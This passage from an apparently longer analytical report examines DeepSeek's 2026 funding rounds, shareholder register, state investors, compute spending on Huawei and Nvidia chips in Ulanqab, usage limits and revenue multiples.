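Subtracting the 105.5 billion yuan raised from the post-money valuation of 605.5 billion leaves a pre-money valuation of 500 billion. Caijing reported a valuation of about that much in August, and according to Zhidongxi, The Information reported in September that DeepSeek was targeting the same valuation. But since 30 October the press has put the post-money valuation at 615.5 billion, 10 billion more than this calculation uses.

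The other investors' payments show which valuation fits better.

| | Reported payment (billion yuan) | At 605.5 billion | At 615.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10.00 | 10.16 |
| China Mobile | 2–8 (range for state-owned institutions) | 8.00 | 8.13 |
| Monolith | 7.5 | 7.50 | 7.62 |
| Boyu | 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.56 |
| Whole round | 105.5 | 105.52 | 107.26 |

The lower valuation matches every reported figure. China Mobile and CITIC Securities would have paid exactly 8 billion, the top of the range Zhidongxi relayed, and CICC's two vehicles would have paid 2 billion together, the bottom of that range. At 615.5 billion, none of the investors would have paid a round number, and the round would have raised almost 2 billion more than anyone has reported.

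A second test doesn't depend on what Tencent paid. The capital created in November makes up 17.43% of DeepSeek's enlarged capital. The 105.5 billion yuan raised is 17.42% of a 605.5 billion yuan valuation, but only 17.14% of a 615.5 billion yuan valuation. The reported round size and valuation can't both be right unless some investors paid a different price or the valuation includes something missing from the register.

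The 10 billion yuan difference may come from shares set aside for staff. Investors often quote a valuation that counts shares a company has promised but not yet created, and a reserve of about 1.6% of DeepSeek would account for the gap. No report mentions such a reserve in this round. A currency conversion probably didn't cause the difference, since 615.5 minus 105.5 is exactly 510. The press figure may also be a typing error, because the two valuations are written in Chinese as 6055 and 6155 in units of 100 million yuan and differ by only one digit. Later reports seem to repeat The Information's number or quote unnamed people close to the deal, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is right.

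The better estimate is therefore 605.5 billion yuan, although it still depends on the reported payments. If it is right, DeepSeek doubled the size of the round without raising the August price. The June investors' shares had gained 42.5% in five months, as the total value of the shares that existed after the June round rose from 350.88 billion yuan to 500 billion.

### The 32,000 yuan outside the partnership

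DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, of which Chengyan received 3,438,974. The remaining 32,237 yuan went to someone else and was worth 0.98 billion yuan at the price the other investors paid.

The holder is almost certainly the National AI Fund. It reportedly invested about 1 billion yuan in the second round, as it had in June, and it is not among Chengyan's partners. 东方财富网's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) also names it as a participant. Reports of the entry mention only one new shareholder because the fund already owned part of DeepSeek. The amount also matches, since Guo puts the fund's June contribution at about 0.98 billion yuan.

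The purchase would raise the fund's stake from 0.28% to about 0.39%. Without it, the stake would have fallen to 0.23%. The fund seems to have kept its direct holding and, with it, the only vote in DeepSeek that Liang doesn't control. None of the reports gives the fund's new stake, so identifying the fund as the buyer is an inference, but the leftover capital matches its usual contribution, which would be a coincidence if the capital belonged to anyone else.

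### The investors behind the funds

Many of Chengyan's partners are funds investing other people's money. The largest, which belongs to Monolith, invested 7.5 billion yuan for about 1.24% of DeepSeek. Its 13 listed clients include the bubble tea chain and the mining company already mentioned, as well as the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the games company Perfect World and Lettall Electronics. A company that supplied 100 million yuan of the fund's investment would own less than 0.02% of DeepSeek, too little to affect most listed companies' results. Such stakes can still move share prices, as Korrun's did in July.

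Some of CATL's 10 billion yuan may also belong to others. The Information attributed the money to the company and its chairman together, and the three funds could have other clients.

More detail is available about a fund managed by Hengdian Capital, part of a business group best known abroad for its film studios. TMTPost's (钛媒体) *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家* (2026) lists the 16 partners that put 1.65 billion yuan into it. Most are companies from Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province.

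| Partner in the Hengdian fund | Business | Commitment (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Chuanhua Group | Chemicals and logistics | 330 |
| Xin'an | Chemicals | 220 |
| Youngor | Clothing | 220 |
| Six Hengdian companies and the fund's manager | Magnets, lighting, finance and others | 550 |
| Robam | Kitchen appliances | 110 |
| Five other investors | Textiles, taxis, media and others | 220 |

About 1.5 billion yuan of this went into DeepSeek, which is consistent with the fund's 1.4348% stake in Chengyan. The rest would be available for fees and other investments. Chuanhua, the largest investor, supplied a fifth of the fund and so owns about 0.05% of DeepSeek through it.

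TMTPost reports that in September DeepSeek asked each client of a fund for at least 100 million yuan and a written account of the data and business cooperation the client could offer. If so, DeepSeek did not apply the minimum strictly, since nine of the fund's 15 limited partners committed less, one of them only 11 million yuan. TMTPost also argues that Hengdian's businesses could supply film footage for training models and factories where the models could be used, but it cites no agreement to do either.

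Putting investors behind funds also kept Chengyan under the 50-partner limit for Chinese limited partnerships. It has 32 partners, counting Chengce, but would have had at least 58 if the known clients of just the Monolith and Hengdian funds had joined directly.

The arrangement may also help with a listing. When regulators count a company's shareholders, they normally treat a registered fund with several investments as one holder, but they count the investors in a single-deal fund individually. TMTPost notes that Hengdian registered its vehicle as a general venture fund. However, about nine tenths of the fund's money is in DeepSeek, so regulators might treat it as a single-deal fund.

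### How much came from the state

The Information reported that state investors supplied 27% of the second round. It has not explained how it classified investors, but readers can reconstruct the figure from the register.

| Investor | Implied payment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| China Mobile | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 3.0 |
| CICC (two vehicles) | 2.0 |
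| Fund linked to SMIC | 1.7 |
| National AI Fund | 1.0 |
| Total | 28.7 |

The total is 27.2% of the round, or 25.6% without the SMIC fund, so The Information probably counted that fund. Zhidongxi's summary does describe SMIC as state-owned.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as the state. This method counts an investor's whole contribution as state money, although several of these companies have private shareholders. CITIC Securities is the most doubtful case, because its state-owned parent holds only about a fifth of its shares. Leaving it out would reduce the state's part of the round to about 20%.

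The count also misses state money inside private funds. Zijin Mining's largest shareholder is a local government company, but its investment counts as Monolith's. Securities Times' (证券时报) *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) found that several big state-owned banks also held tiny indirect stakes in the June round, through the National Green Development Fund, a state-backed fund missing from the usual lists of June investors. The article doesn't give the amount or the route.

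The rise from 2% in June to 27% is also somewhat exaggerated, because the June total includes Liang's own money. But the state-linked investors put in nearly 30 times as much in the second round as in the first, and no choice of definition accounts for that increase.

The investors in the table own about 5% of DeepSeek between them, including what the National AI Fund bought in June.

### Liang's stake and the total for both rounds

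IT Home estimated that Liang now owns 67.42% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. It gave no calculation, but the same figure can be worked out from the earlier entries. Liang holds 5.1 million yuan of registered capital in his own name, and another 8.329 million through Ningbo Cheng'en, the older partnership, if his share of it hasn't changed since the spring. Together that is 13.429 million yuan, or 67.42% of the 19.918707 million total.

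DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* (2026) confirms that Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en are still shareholders. If neither they nor Hangzhou Chengli, the partnership from June, bought or sold anything in November, the ownership is as follows:

| Direct shareholder | Registered capital (million yuan) | Stake before | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 9.900 | 60.19% | 49.70% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 5.100 | 31.01% | 25.60% |
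| Hangzhou Chengyan | 3.439 | – | 17.27% |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 1.402 | 8.52% | 7.04% |
| National AI Fund (inferred) | 0.078 | 0.28% | 0.39% |

Outside investors own just under a quarter of DeepSeek. Liang owns the rest, except for 7.9% that the other partners in Ningbo Cheng'en hold through it. Liang controls about 99.6% of the votes, and would still have almost half of them without Ningbo Cheng'en.

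Tencent has about 4% after paying 20 billion yuan over the two rounds.

Liang's stake has shrunk, but it is worth more on paper. After June he owned about 82% of the company, worth some 286 billion yuan at a valuation of 350.88 billion. His current 67.42% is worth about 408 billion yuan at the second-round price. Guo reported that the Hurun rich list, published on 27 October, put his fortune at 280 billion yuan and ranked him seventh in China. That is close to the value of his stake in June, so Hurun had probably not yet used the new price.

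The two rounds together brought in about 156.5 billion yuan, or $23 billion, of which about 136.5 billion was outside money:

| | June round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) | Total (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investors | 31 | 105.5 | 136.5 |
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | – | 20 |
| Total | 51 | 105.5 | 156.5 |

The total for outside money is more reliable than the larger total, which also depends on press reports of Liang's contribution. The register supports the outside total in both rounds, once one or two disclosed or reported payments establish the price.

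## What the money is for: chips, data centres and staff

DeepSeek has not published a budget for the money. The Shanghai Securities News reported on 22 October that the second round would pay for model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment. Global Times, which relayed the report, described computing power as the round's central priority. Neither newspaper said how much would go to each purpose.

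Recruitment is probably the smallest item. In September DeepSeek advertised about 150 new posts, mainly for senior engineers. If each cost 2 million yuan a year, the total would be 300 million yuan, or 0.3% of the second round. Star researchers cost far more, but even ten of them, each on the 100 million yuan a year that ByteDance reportedly paid for one DeepSeek researcher, would cost only about 1% of the round annually. DeepSeek also pays its staff partly in options, which use shares instead of cash. The other two purposes largely overlap, because compute is the main cost of training a model. Compute must therefore take up nearly all of the money.

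### The data centre in Ulanqab

In late July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to add 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek would build some of it and rent the rest from other companies, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. No report gives the split. Two people familiar with the plan said DeepSeek wanted at least part of the site running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek did not comment.

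The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, because this limits how many chips they can run. A 1-gigawatt site at full load uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as all the households in a medium-sized city, according to 投中网's *梁文锋的500亿，投向一座北方小城* (2026). It would be far larger than any AI data centre a Chinese company was then running, according to Bloomberg, but smaller than the American projects of 3 and 5 gigawatts.

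DeepSeek's job advertisements are the best evidence that the plan is real. In April it advertised for data centre staff in Ulanqab, its first posts outside Hangzhou and Beijing. In a later advertisement, it told applicants they would help build a gigawatt-scale campus. The company may already have been using other firms' buildings there. Liu Xihe 刘溪禾 (2026), in *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek*, inferred this from material in which the city's data bureau listed DeepSeek among the companies with model-training projects in Ulanqab.

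The city has three main attractions:

- **Climate.** The average temperature is about 4°C, so cooling the servers takes less electricity.
- **Electricity.** Some computing centres pay about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to 虎嗅网's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026), against 0.6–0.7 yuan for industry in eastern China.
- **Distance.** DeepSeek's engineers can get there from Beijing in about two hours by train. Data makes the round trip in about 4 milliseconds, too short a delay for a chatbot's users to notice.

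At these prices, electricity for a gigawatt running all year would cost about 3.1 billion yuan in Ulanqab and 5.3–6.1 billion in the east. For a decade, the city's climate and cheap power attracted mostly data storage and backup. Liu Xihe thinks the local grid changed that. Western Inner Mongolia has its own grid company, separate from the national one, which makes it easier to connect a data centre directly to wind and solar farms.

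Other large projects nearby are easy to confuse with DeepSeek's. The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab on 6 August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts (Global Times, *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan*, 2026). Huawei owns a separate large data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia.

By September, DeepSeek could have spent some of the June money on land, design work and deposits in Ulanqab, but probably not much more. Bloomberg was still describing a plan six weeks after the June round closed, and the chips that DeepSeek wants for the site were not due until the last quarter of 2026. Some Chinese reports nevertheless suggest that DeepSeek has already spent the money there. The Japanese edition of People's Daily Online wrote on 1 September that the company had put it straight into the project (人民網日本語版's *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー*),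 and 投中网 wrote that the money had hardly stayed in DeepSeek's account.

### Huawei's chips for users, Nvidia's for training

In September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had chosen Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators. The company plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Accelerators are chips for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's equivalents. DeepSeek intends to use the Huawei chips for inference, which means running finished models for users, and has no current plans to train models on them.

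This matches the state of Chinese chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had done well at inference but were struggling with training, which is much more complex. Inference can be divided among many small groups of chips that work independently. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results continually for weeks, so slow connections or frequent faults in a few chips can hold up the rest.

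Software has been another obstacle. Most AI programs are written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and developers have to adapt them before they run well on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has spent much of the autumn on this:

| Date (2026) | What DeepSeek released |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Programming tools for Ascend chips, developed with Huawei |
| 20 October | DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips |
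| 1 December | The version of DeepInfer that it uses on Ascend chips in its own service |

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) covers the first of these releases, and TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) covers the second.

With the December release, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, its smaller and cheaper model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarised measurements that DeepSeek published from two hours of operation. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. Half received the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, much faster than people read.

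The figures show that Huawei's chips can serve real users quickly. But DeepSeek chose the two hours, and most of the input was cached, so the system reused work it had already done on the same text. "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. DeepSeek gave no comparable figures for V4-Pro, its larger model.

DeepSeek still needs Nvidia's chips for training, and US export controls make them hard to get. A year after banning exports of the A100, the United States extended the ban to the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules for the H200, a powerful previous-generation chip, and began to consider export applications case by case. It kept the ban on the newer Blackwell chips, including the B300. Prices that The Information reported in October show that some B300 servers reach China anyway.

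DeepSeek has been accused of evading the controls by using banned Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report carried by InfoMoney, *DeepSeek, startup chinesa de IA, monta datacenter bilionário de 1 GW* (2026). DeepInfer's support for Blackwell doesn't confirm the accusations, because DeepSeek published the code for anyone to use, and companies in other countries can buy Blackwell chips legally. DeepSeek could also have tested the code on rented machines abroad.

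Analysts quoted by the finance portal 中财网 in *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权* (2026) expect that moving users' requests to Ascend chips will also free DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training. The gain is limited by the number of Nvidia chips DeepSeek already has.

### Larger models

The analyst who put DeepSeek's models above 2 trillion parameters, and most leading Chinese models at 5–8 trillion next year, also told the Shanghai Securities News that some could reach about 10 trillion. V3 gives an idea of what this would cost. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A model with 6 trillion parameters and the same proportions would use about 330 billion, nine times as many. If DeepSeek also trained it on twice as much text, the training would take 18 times as much computation:

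18 × 2.788 million GPU-hours ≈ 50 million GPU-hours

V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s would need almost three years for this. To finish in two months, DeepSeek would need about 34,000 such chips.

At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, renting chips for the final training run of even a much larger model would cost only about $100 million, less than 1% of the second round. The greater expense is having tens of thousands of chips available at once, including enough for experiments and failed attempts. A laboratory that can't rent that many chips in one place has to buy them, and so pays for their whole working life in advance.

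### Heavier use

Use of DeepSeek's models is also growing. On 4 November its official service for developers had 1.54 million users and processed about 92 trillion tokens, according to figures from the team behind Harness, DeepSeek's software for running agents. Song Sihang 宋思杭 (2026) notes in *压力给到梁文锋一边了* that the count leaves out people who used the models through other companies or on their own machines.

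That is about 60 million tokens per user in one day, as much text as several hundred novels. Agents account for most of it, because an agent works in many small steps and usually resends the whole history of the task to the model at each step. Song describes a user who pasted in three links and exchanged three messages with the system. The system made 854 requests in about five minutes, because the first agent handed work to other agents, which passed it on to more. If each request had been as long as the average in DeepSeek's December figures, this conversation would have used 84 million tokens.

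The 92 trillion overstates the load on the chips because much of the repeated text is cached. DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of the normal off-peak price for cached input, which suggests that processing it takes far less work. Agents still use much more compute than chatbots, and each improvement in the models makes it worthwhile to give them longer tasks.

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. The October version of V4.1 Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens there in the week ending 15 November, more than any other model, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. That is about 8.5 trillion a day, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek's own service handled on 4 November. Some of this work may not have used DeepSeek's chips, since anyone can run its published models.

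### The shortage in November

Two weeks after the Harness team announced the record, many free users of DeepSeek found they could no longer use it as much. Yicai Global reported their complaints on 17 November, the day the second round entered the company register.

Some users received a notice after less than two hours that the servers were busy and they had reached their daily limit. DeepSeek had cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters. It also stopped people from continuing long conversations after seven days of inactivity, and sometimes after three. These changes had little effect on people who asked a few questions a day, but they disrupted the work of those who used the chatbot to revise papers or organise long documents.

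DeepSeek announced no new policy and did not say whether it would lift the limits. An industry insider told Yicai that the company might have to divide its compute between training, paying developers and free users. If so, free users are the obvious group to restrict, because they bring in no revenue and can't claim a breach of contract. The limits could also be a step towards a paid version of the chatbot, as some users suspected. Song warns that the size of the shortage can't be judged from the limits.

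DeepSeek's statements about V4-Pro are better evidence of a shortage. It told customers that a lack of high-end compute was limiting the service and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei's new systems arrived in quantity, according to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). If DeepSeek wanted only to push people towards a subscription, it would have no reason to hold back a service that developers were already paying for.

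DeepSeek had agreed on about 105.5 billion yuan of new money a few weeks before the limits appeared, and had received the June money months earlier, but it could not turn either sum into chips immediately. The Ascend 950DT was only just entering production, and delivery of all 160,000 may take more than a year, according to 电脑商情在线. The buildings in Ulanqab will not be ready before late 2027, and Nvidia's best chips are scarce in China at any price. Some of the October money may not have reached DeepSeek by mid-November.

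Renting is the fastest way to add capacity, and DeepSeek already does some of it. 投中网 attributes DeepSeek's low costs in the V3 and R1 period to rented compute, but DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the claim is more plausible for serving users than for training. There appears to be plenty to rent, since Chinese AI data centres use less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average, according to 虎嗅网. But much of the idle capacity may be older chips, or small clusters that can't run a large model efficiently, and DeepSeek would have to adapt its software to each type.

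### What 100 billion yuan can buy

Reported prices allow only a rough estimate of how much compute the second round could pay for, because they come from the press and not from contracts.

1. A 1-gigawatt AI data centre costs 160–170 billion yuan in China, chips included, according to brokers' estimates cited by 投中网. The midpoint is 165 billion.
2. Envision says its 2-gigawatt campus can support a million GPUs. That is 2 kilowatts for each, including cooling and other equipment, so 1 gigawatt can support about 500,000.
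3. Huawei's quoted price for the Ascend 950DT had risen above 250,000 yuan by September, according to 虎嗅网. At that price, 500,000 of them cost 125 billion yuan.
4. This leaves 40 billion yuan per gigawatt for buildings, networks, power and cooling, or 80,000 yuan per chip.

Each installed Ascend chip therefore costs about 330,000 yuan:

100 billion yuan ÷ 330,000 yuan ≈ 303,000 chips

At 2 kilowatts each, they would need about 0.6 gigawatts. The same method gives a very different result for Nvidia chips. A server with eight B300s cost about 19 million yuan in China in October, or nearly 2.4 million per chip. That was more than five times the price in most countries, so a buyer elsewhere would have paid less than 475,000 yuan per chip.

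| Accelerator | Price per chip (yuan) | Chips for 100 billion yuan | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 250,000 | About 300,000 | 0.6 GW |
| Nvidia B300 at the Chinese price | 2.4 million | About 41,000 | 0.08 GW |
| Nvidia B300 at the price elsewhere | Under 475,000 | More than 180,000 | Over 0.36 GW |

The last row agrees fairly well with an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He has put the cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre with the most advanced chips at up to $50 billion, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *DeepSeek擬在內蒙古建大型AI數據中心* (2026). At $50 billion per gigawatt, 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) would buy 0.3 gigawatts.

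The least certain assumption is how much power each chip needs. If an Ascend 950DT needed 3 kilowatts instead of 2, a 0.6-gigawatt site could power only about 200,000 of them. But the rows would stay in the same order because the B300 is so expensive in China.

One B300 also does more work than one Ascend chip. 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) reports that an Ascend 950DT running V4.1 Flash could earn 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, against 318 yuan for a chip on an unnamed comparison platform. Lower earnings mean that the Ascend chip processes less paid work, so the cost advantage the portal claims for Huawei depends on what each chip cost.

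If the other platform used B300s, the Ascend chip did 37% as much work for about a tenth of the B300's price in China, making it much better value. At the B300's price outside China, the B300 would have been better value. The export controls have made Huawei's chips competitive for inference in China by raising the price of Nvidia's, even though each Huawei chip is slower.

The planned 160,000 Ascend chips would cost about 40 billion yuan at the quoted price, or 53 billion once installed. They would need about a third of a gigawatt, which is consistent with Bloomberg's report that they would fill only part of the site. Filling the whole gigawatt site would cost slightly more than the 156.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in the two rounds. Renting some of the capacity would spread the cost over several years.

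Ulanqab's cheap electricity would save a gigawatt site 2–3 billion yuan a year compared with eastern China. Chips would cost 25 billion yuan a year if DeepSeek replaced 125 billion yuan of them every five years. Keeping the chips busy therefore matters much more than cheap electricity, because a site that used 30% of its capacity would spend twice as much on chips for each token as one that used 60%.

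### Other companies' budgets

The two rounds were the largest reported for a Chinese AI start-up, but the big technology companies plan to spend more. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance intended to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026, more than half of it on AI chips. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on data centres in the United States, and Altman said OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to compute over eight years.

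| Company | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $23 billion | All the money from both rounds |
| ByteDance | $24 billion | Planned investment in 2026 |
| Alibaba | $57 billion | Planned investment over three years |
| Anthropic | $50 billion | Announced US data centres |
| OpenAI | $1,400 billion | Commitments over about eight years |

These plans were made before 2026 began and cover different things, so the table is only a guide to scale. ByteDance's budget includes ordinary data centres for TikTok and its other apps. OpenAI's total is mostly capacity that partners will build and OpenAI is due to pay for later, though it may not be able to. Alibaba's plan averages about 127 billion yuan a year.

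If DeepSeek spent everything it has raised so far by the end of 2028, it would spend about 70 billion yuan a year, less than half of ByteDance's budget for 2026. That would still be a huge increase, since DeepSeek's total costs ran at about 2 billion yuan a year in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek also has only one business to spend the money on. However, it will not match OpenAI unless it can get the same results with far less compute, which has been its strength so far.

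### Chips or cash

Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on chips, not money. The analysts Shan and Patel still held this view in October, writing in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They argue that Huawei and DeepSeek depend on each other, because Huawei needs a leading laboratory to prove that its chips work and DeepSeek, which has the models and the engineers, needs chips. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

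The events of November support them, since DeepSeek was turning free users away despite having more money than ever. Space was not the obstacle either. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Ulanqab's main technology zone had 720,000 server racks in October, but only 460,000 were in operation. Many of the unused racks may lack the power and cooling that AI chips need, but a city short of buildings would be unlikely to leave more than a third of these racks unused.

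Money and chip supply are linked limits, because a company with enough cash can outbid others for scarce chips. With the second round, DeepSeek could buy tens of thousands of B300s, if sellers had that many, at a price few Chinese laboratories could afford. It could also pay Huawei in advance for a place near the front of the queue. Even so, its money would buy far fewer chips than it would elsewhere.

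I think DeepSeek will be limited more by chip supply than by cash until at least the end of 2027, but that could reverse afterwards. If Huawei delivers on time and the Ulanqab site opens, DeepSeek will have to pay for a gigawatt of capacity that costs about as much as it has raised, while also paying for research and replacing older chips. Training is an exception, because more money from investors won't lift the export ban and DeepSeek doesn't yet plan to train on the Huawei chips it has chosen for Ulanqab.

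Some of the new shareholders may help DeepSeek more with equipment, data centres and chips than with money. CATL sells power equipment to data centres, and China Mobile already has a data centre in Ulanqab. SMIC, the chipmaker linked to one of the funds in the second round, manufactures Ascend chips for Huawei. No report describes a supply agreement between DeepSeek and any of these companies, and SMIC's factories also have to make chips for Huawei's other customers, several of which compete with DeepSeek for the same chips.

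## Revenue, prices and the planned stock market listing

In the months after the June round, DeepSeek's revenue more than doubled. The company raised its prices, then partly lowered them, and began preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. The investors' money paid for much of the expansion, but the growth in sales mostly had other causes.

### From 475 million yuan to $1 billion a year

DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. Most of it probably came late in that period. On 15 July, The Information put annualised revenue at $400–500 million, as Zhidongxi's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) noted. At that rate, DeepSeek would have earned at least 220 million yuan in July alone, nearly half of the seven-month total. A late surge is plausible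 because DeepSeek had released V4 at the end of April.

DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by September, two people with direct knowledge told The Information. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is about 560 million yuan a month, more than the company's total revenue for the first seven months of the year.

DeepSeek's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, was 44.6% for January to July. On sales to developers it was 82.9%. The 44.6% figure is the fairer one to compare with OpenAI's 39% and the 63% that Anthropic expects for 2026, because those are also margins for whole companies. *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍*, by Zhang Yaqi 张雅琦, compares them with the 82.9% instead.

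The 82.9% margin agrees well with what Liang reportedly told investors in May, that a server earns back its price in about ten months. A server that lasts five years would then earn six times its price, so its price would be about 17% of revenue, leaving a margin of 83% before electricity.

The gap between the two margins also gives a rough estimate of the free chatbot's cost. If nearly all revenue came from developers, serving them cost about 80 million yuan of DeepSeek's total cost of service of about 263 million. The remaining 180 million or so presumably went mostly on serving free users.

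The reported loss of 715 million yuan leaves out most of DeepSeek's spending on AI infrastructure, which includes rented servers, chips and other equipment. According to Zhidongxi's summary, this spending was about 11 billion yuan in the same seven months, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025. DeepSeek's revenue and loss imply total costs of only 1.19 billion yuan, so at least 9.8 billion of the spending had not yet been recorded as a cost. DeepSeek will record it gradually, adding about 2 billion yuan a year to its costs if the equipment lasts five years.

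This spending is the change most clearly due to investors. Eleven billion yuan is about twice High-Flyer's estimated 2025 revenue, so Liang could hardly have paid it from the fund's earnings. Much of the money probably came from the June round.

### The price rise in August and the cut in September

On 17 August DeepSeek raised its prices for developers and began charging twice as much at peak times. Less than a month later it cut the prices of its Flash models, as Yicai's (第一财经) *DeepSeek官宣降价，最高降幅60%* (2026) reported. The last column below gives the cost of a hypothetical but typical agent job that reads 10 million cached tokens and 1 million new ones, and writes 200,000.

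| Flash models, yuan per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output | Example job (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 August | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 1.60 |
| From 17 August, off-peak | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.90 |
| From 17 August, peak | 0.10 | 3 | 9 | 5.80 |
| From 10 September, off-peak | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| From 10 September, peak | 0.04 | 2 | 8 | 4.00 |

The job still costs 25% more than in July at off-peak times and two and a half times as much at peak times. V4-Pro's prices rose more steeply in August, and its peak price for cached input went up twelvefold.

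Peak hours are 9:00–12:00 and 14:00–18:00 Beijing time on weekdays. American office hours fall outside them, so the higher rate mainly affects users in Asia and morning users in Europe.

Higher prices could account for most of the growth between July and September. If a third of the work falls in peak hours and customers did not change their usage, the August prices would have multiplied revenue from jobs like this one by 2.4, and the September prices by 1.7. The $1 billion rate may also partly reflect the few weeks when prices were highest.

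Heavier use has probably made up for the cut since then. DeepSeek's service for developers processed about 92 trillion tokens on 4 November. With the same mix of tokens as in the example, and a third of them at peak prices, that would bring in about 22 million yuan a day, or $1.2 billion a year. But if 97% of the tokens were cached input instead of 89%, the estimate would fall below $0.5 billion a year.

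The shortage of compute explains the price rise better than DeepSeek's fundraising does. Peak pricing encourages developers to move less urgent work to the evening, when chips would otherwise stand idle. DeepSeek did announce the rise in early August, just as it restarted the second round, and higher revenue helps a company that is selling shares. But it lowered prices again on 10 September, while it was still negotiating with investors. A company trying to improve its figures for them would have waited.

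Lower costs help explain the price cut. DeepSeek's release note for V4.1 Flash (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that uses only 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. Its cache needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk storage that the previous generation's did. DeepSeek said it was passing the savings on to customers.

### Charging for tools

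On 13 November DeepSeek began selling developers the tools behind its own app, including web search, file reading and speech. A developer can use them to build a complete copy of the app, and DeepSeek published the code for a simple front end to make this easier, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开放“全家桶”应用API* (2026). The tools cost extra on top of the tokens:

| Tool | Price, from 东方财富网's *DeepSeek开放全家桶应用API* (2026) |
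|---|---|
| Web search or fetching a page | 5 yuan per 1,000 requests |
| Reading text in images | 1.5 yuan per 1,000 pages |
| Speech recognition | 0.39 yuan an hour |
| Speech synthesis | 1.5 yuan per 10,000 characters |

OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, about 13 times DeepSeek's price. At that lower price, DeepSeek would need about 370 million search requests a day to bring in $100 million a year, so the tools are more likely to attract developers than to earn much directly.

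DeepSeek has not announced a subscription for its chatbot. The main sign that it may be planning one is the limits it placed on free users in November, but a chip shortage could explain those equally well. It has a financial reason to introduce a subscription, since the free chatbot seems to cost more to run than the whole paid service for developers.

### Ninety times revenue

The second round valued DeepSeek at about 605.5 billion yuan, or $90 billion:

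605.5 billion yuan ÷ 6.7 billion yuan of annualised revenue ≈ 90

The table compares this ratio with those of four other companies. The dates matter because revenue at all of them was growing fast.

| Company | Value | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, June round | $52 billion (June) | $0.4–0.5 billion (July) | 104–130 |
| DeepSeek, second round | $90 billion (October) | $1 billion (September) | 90 |
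| Anthropic | $380 billion (February) | $14 billion (February) | 27 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion (March) | $24 billion (March) | 36 |
| Zhipu | $95 billion (17 June) | About $0.25 billion (March) | 380 |
| MiniMax | $17.7 billion (17 June) | $0.15 billion (February) | 118 |

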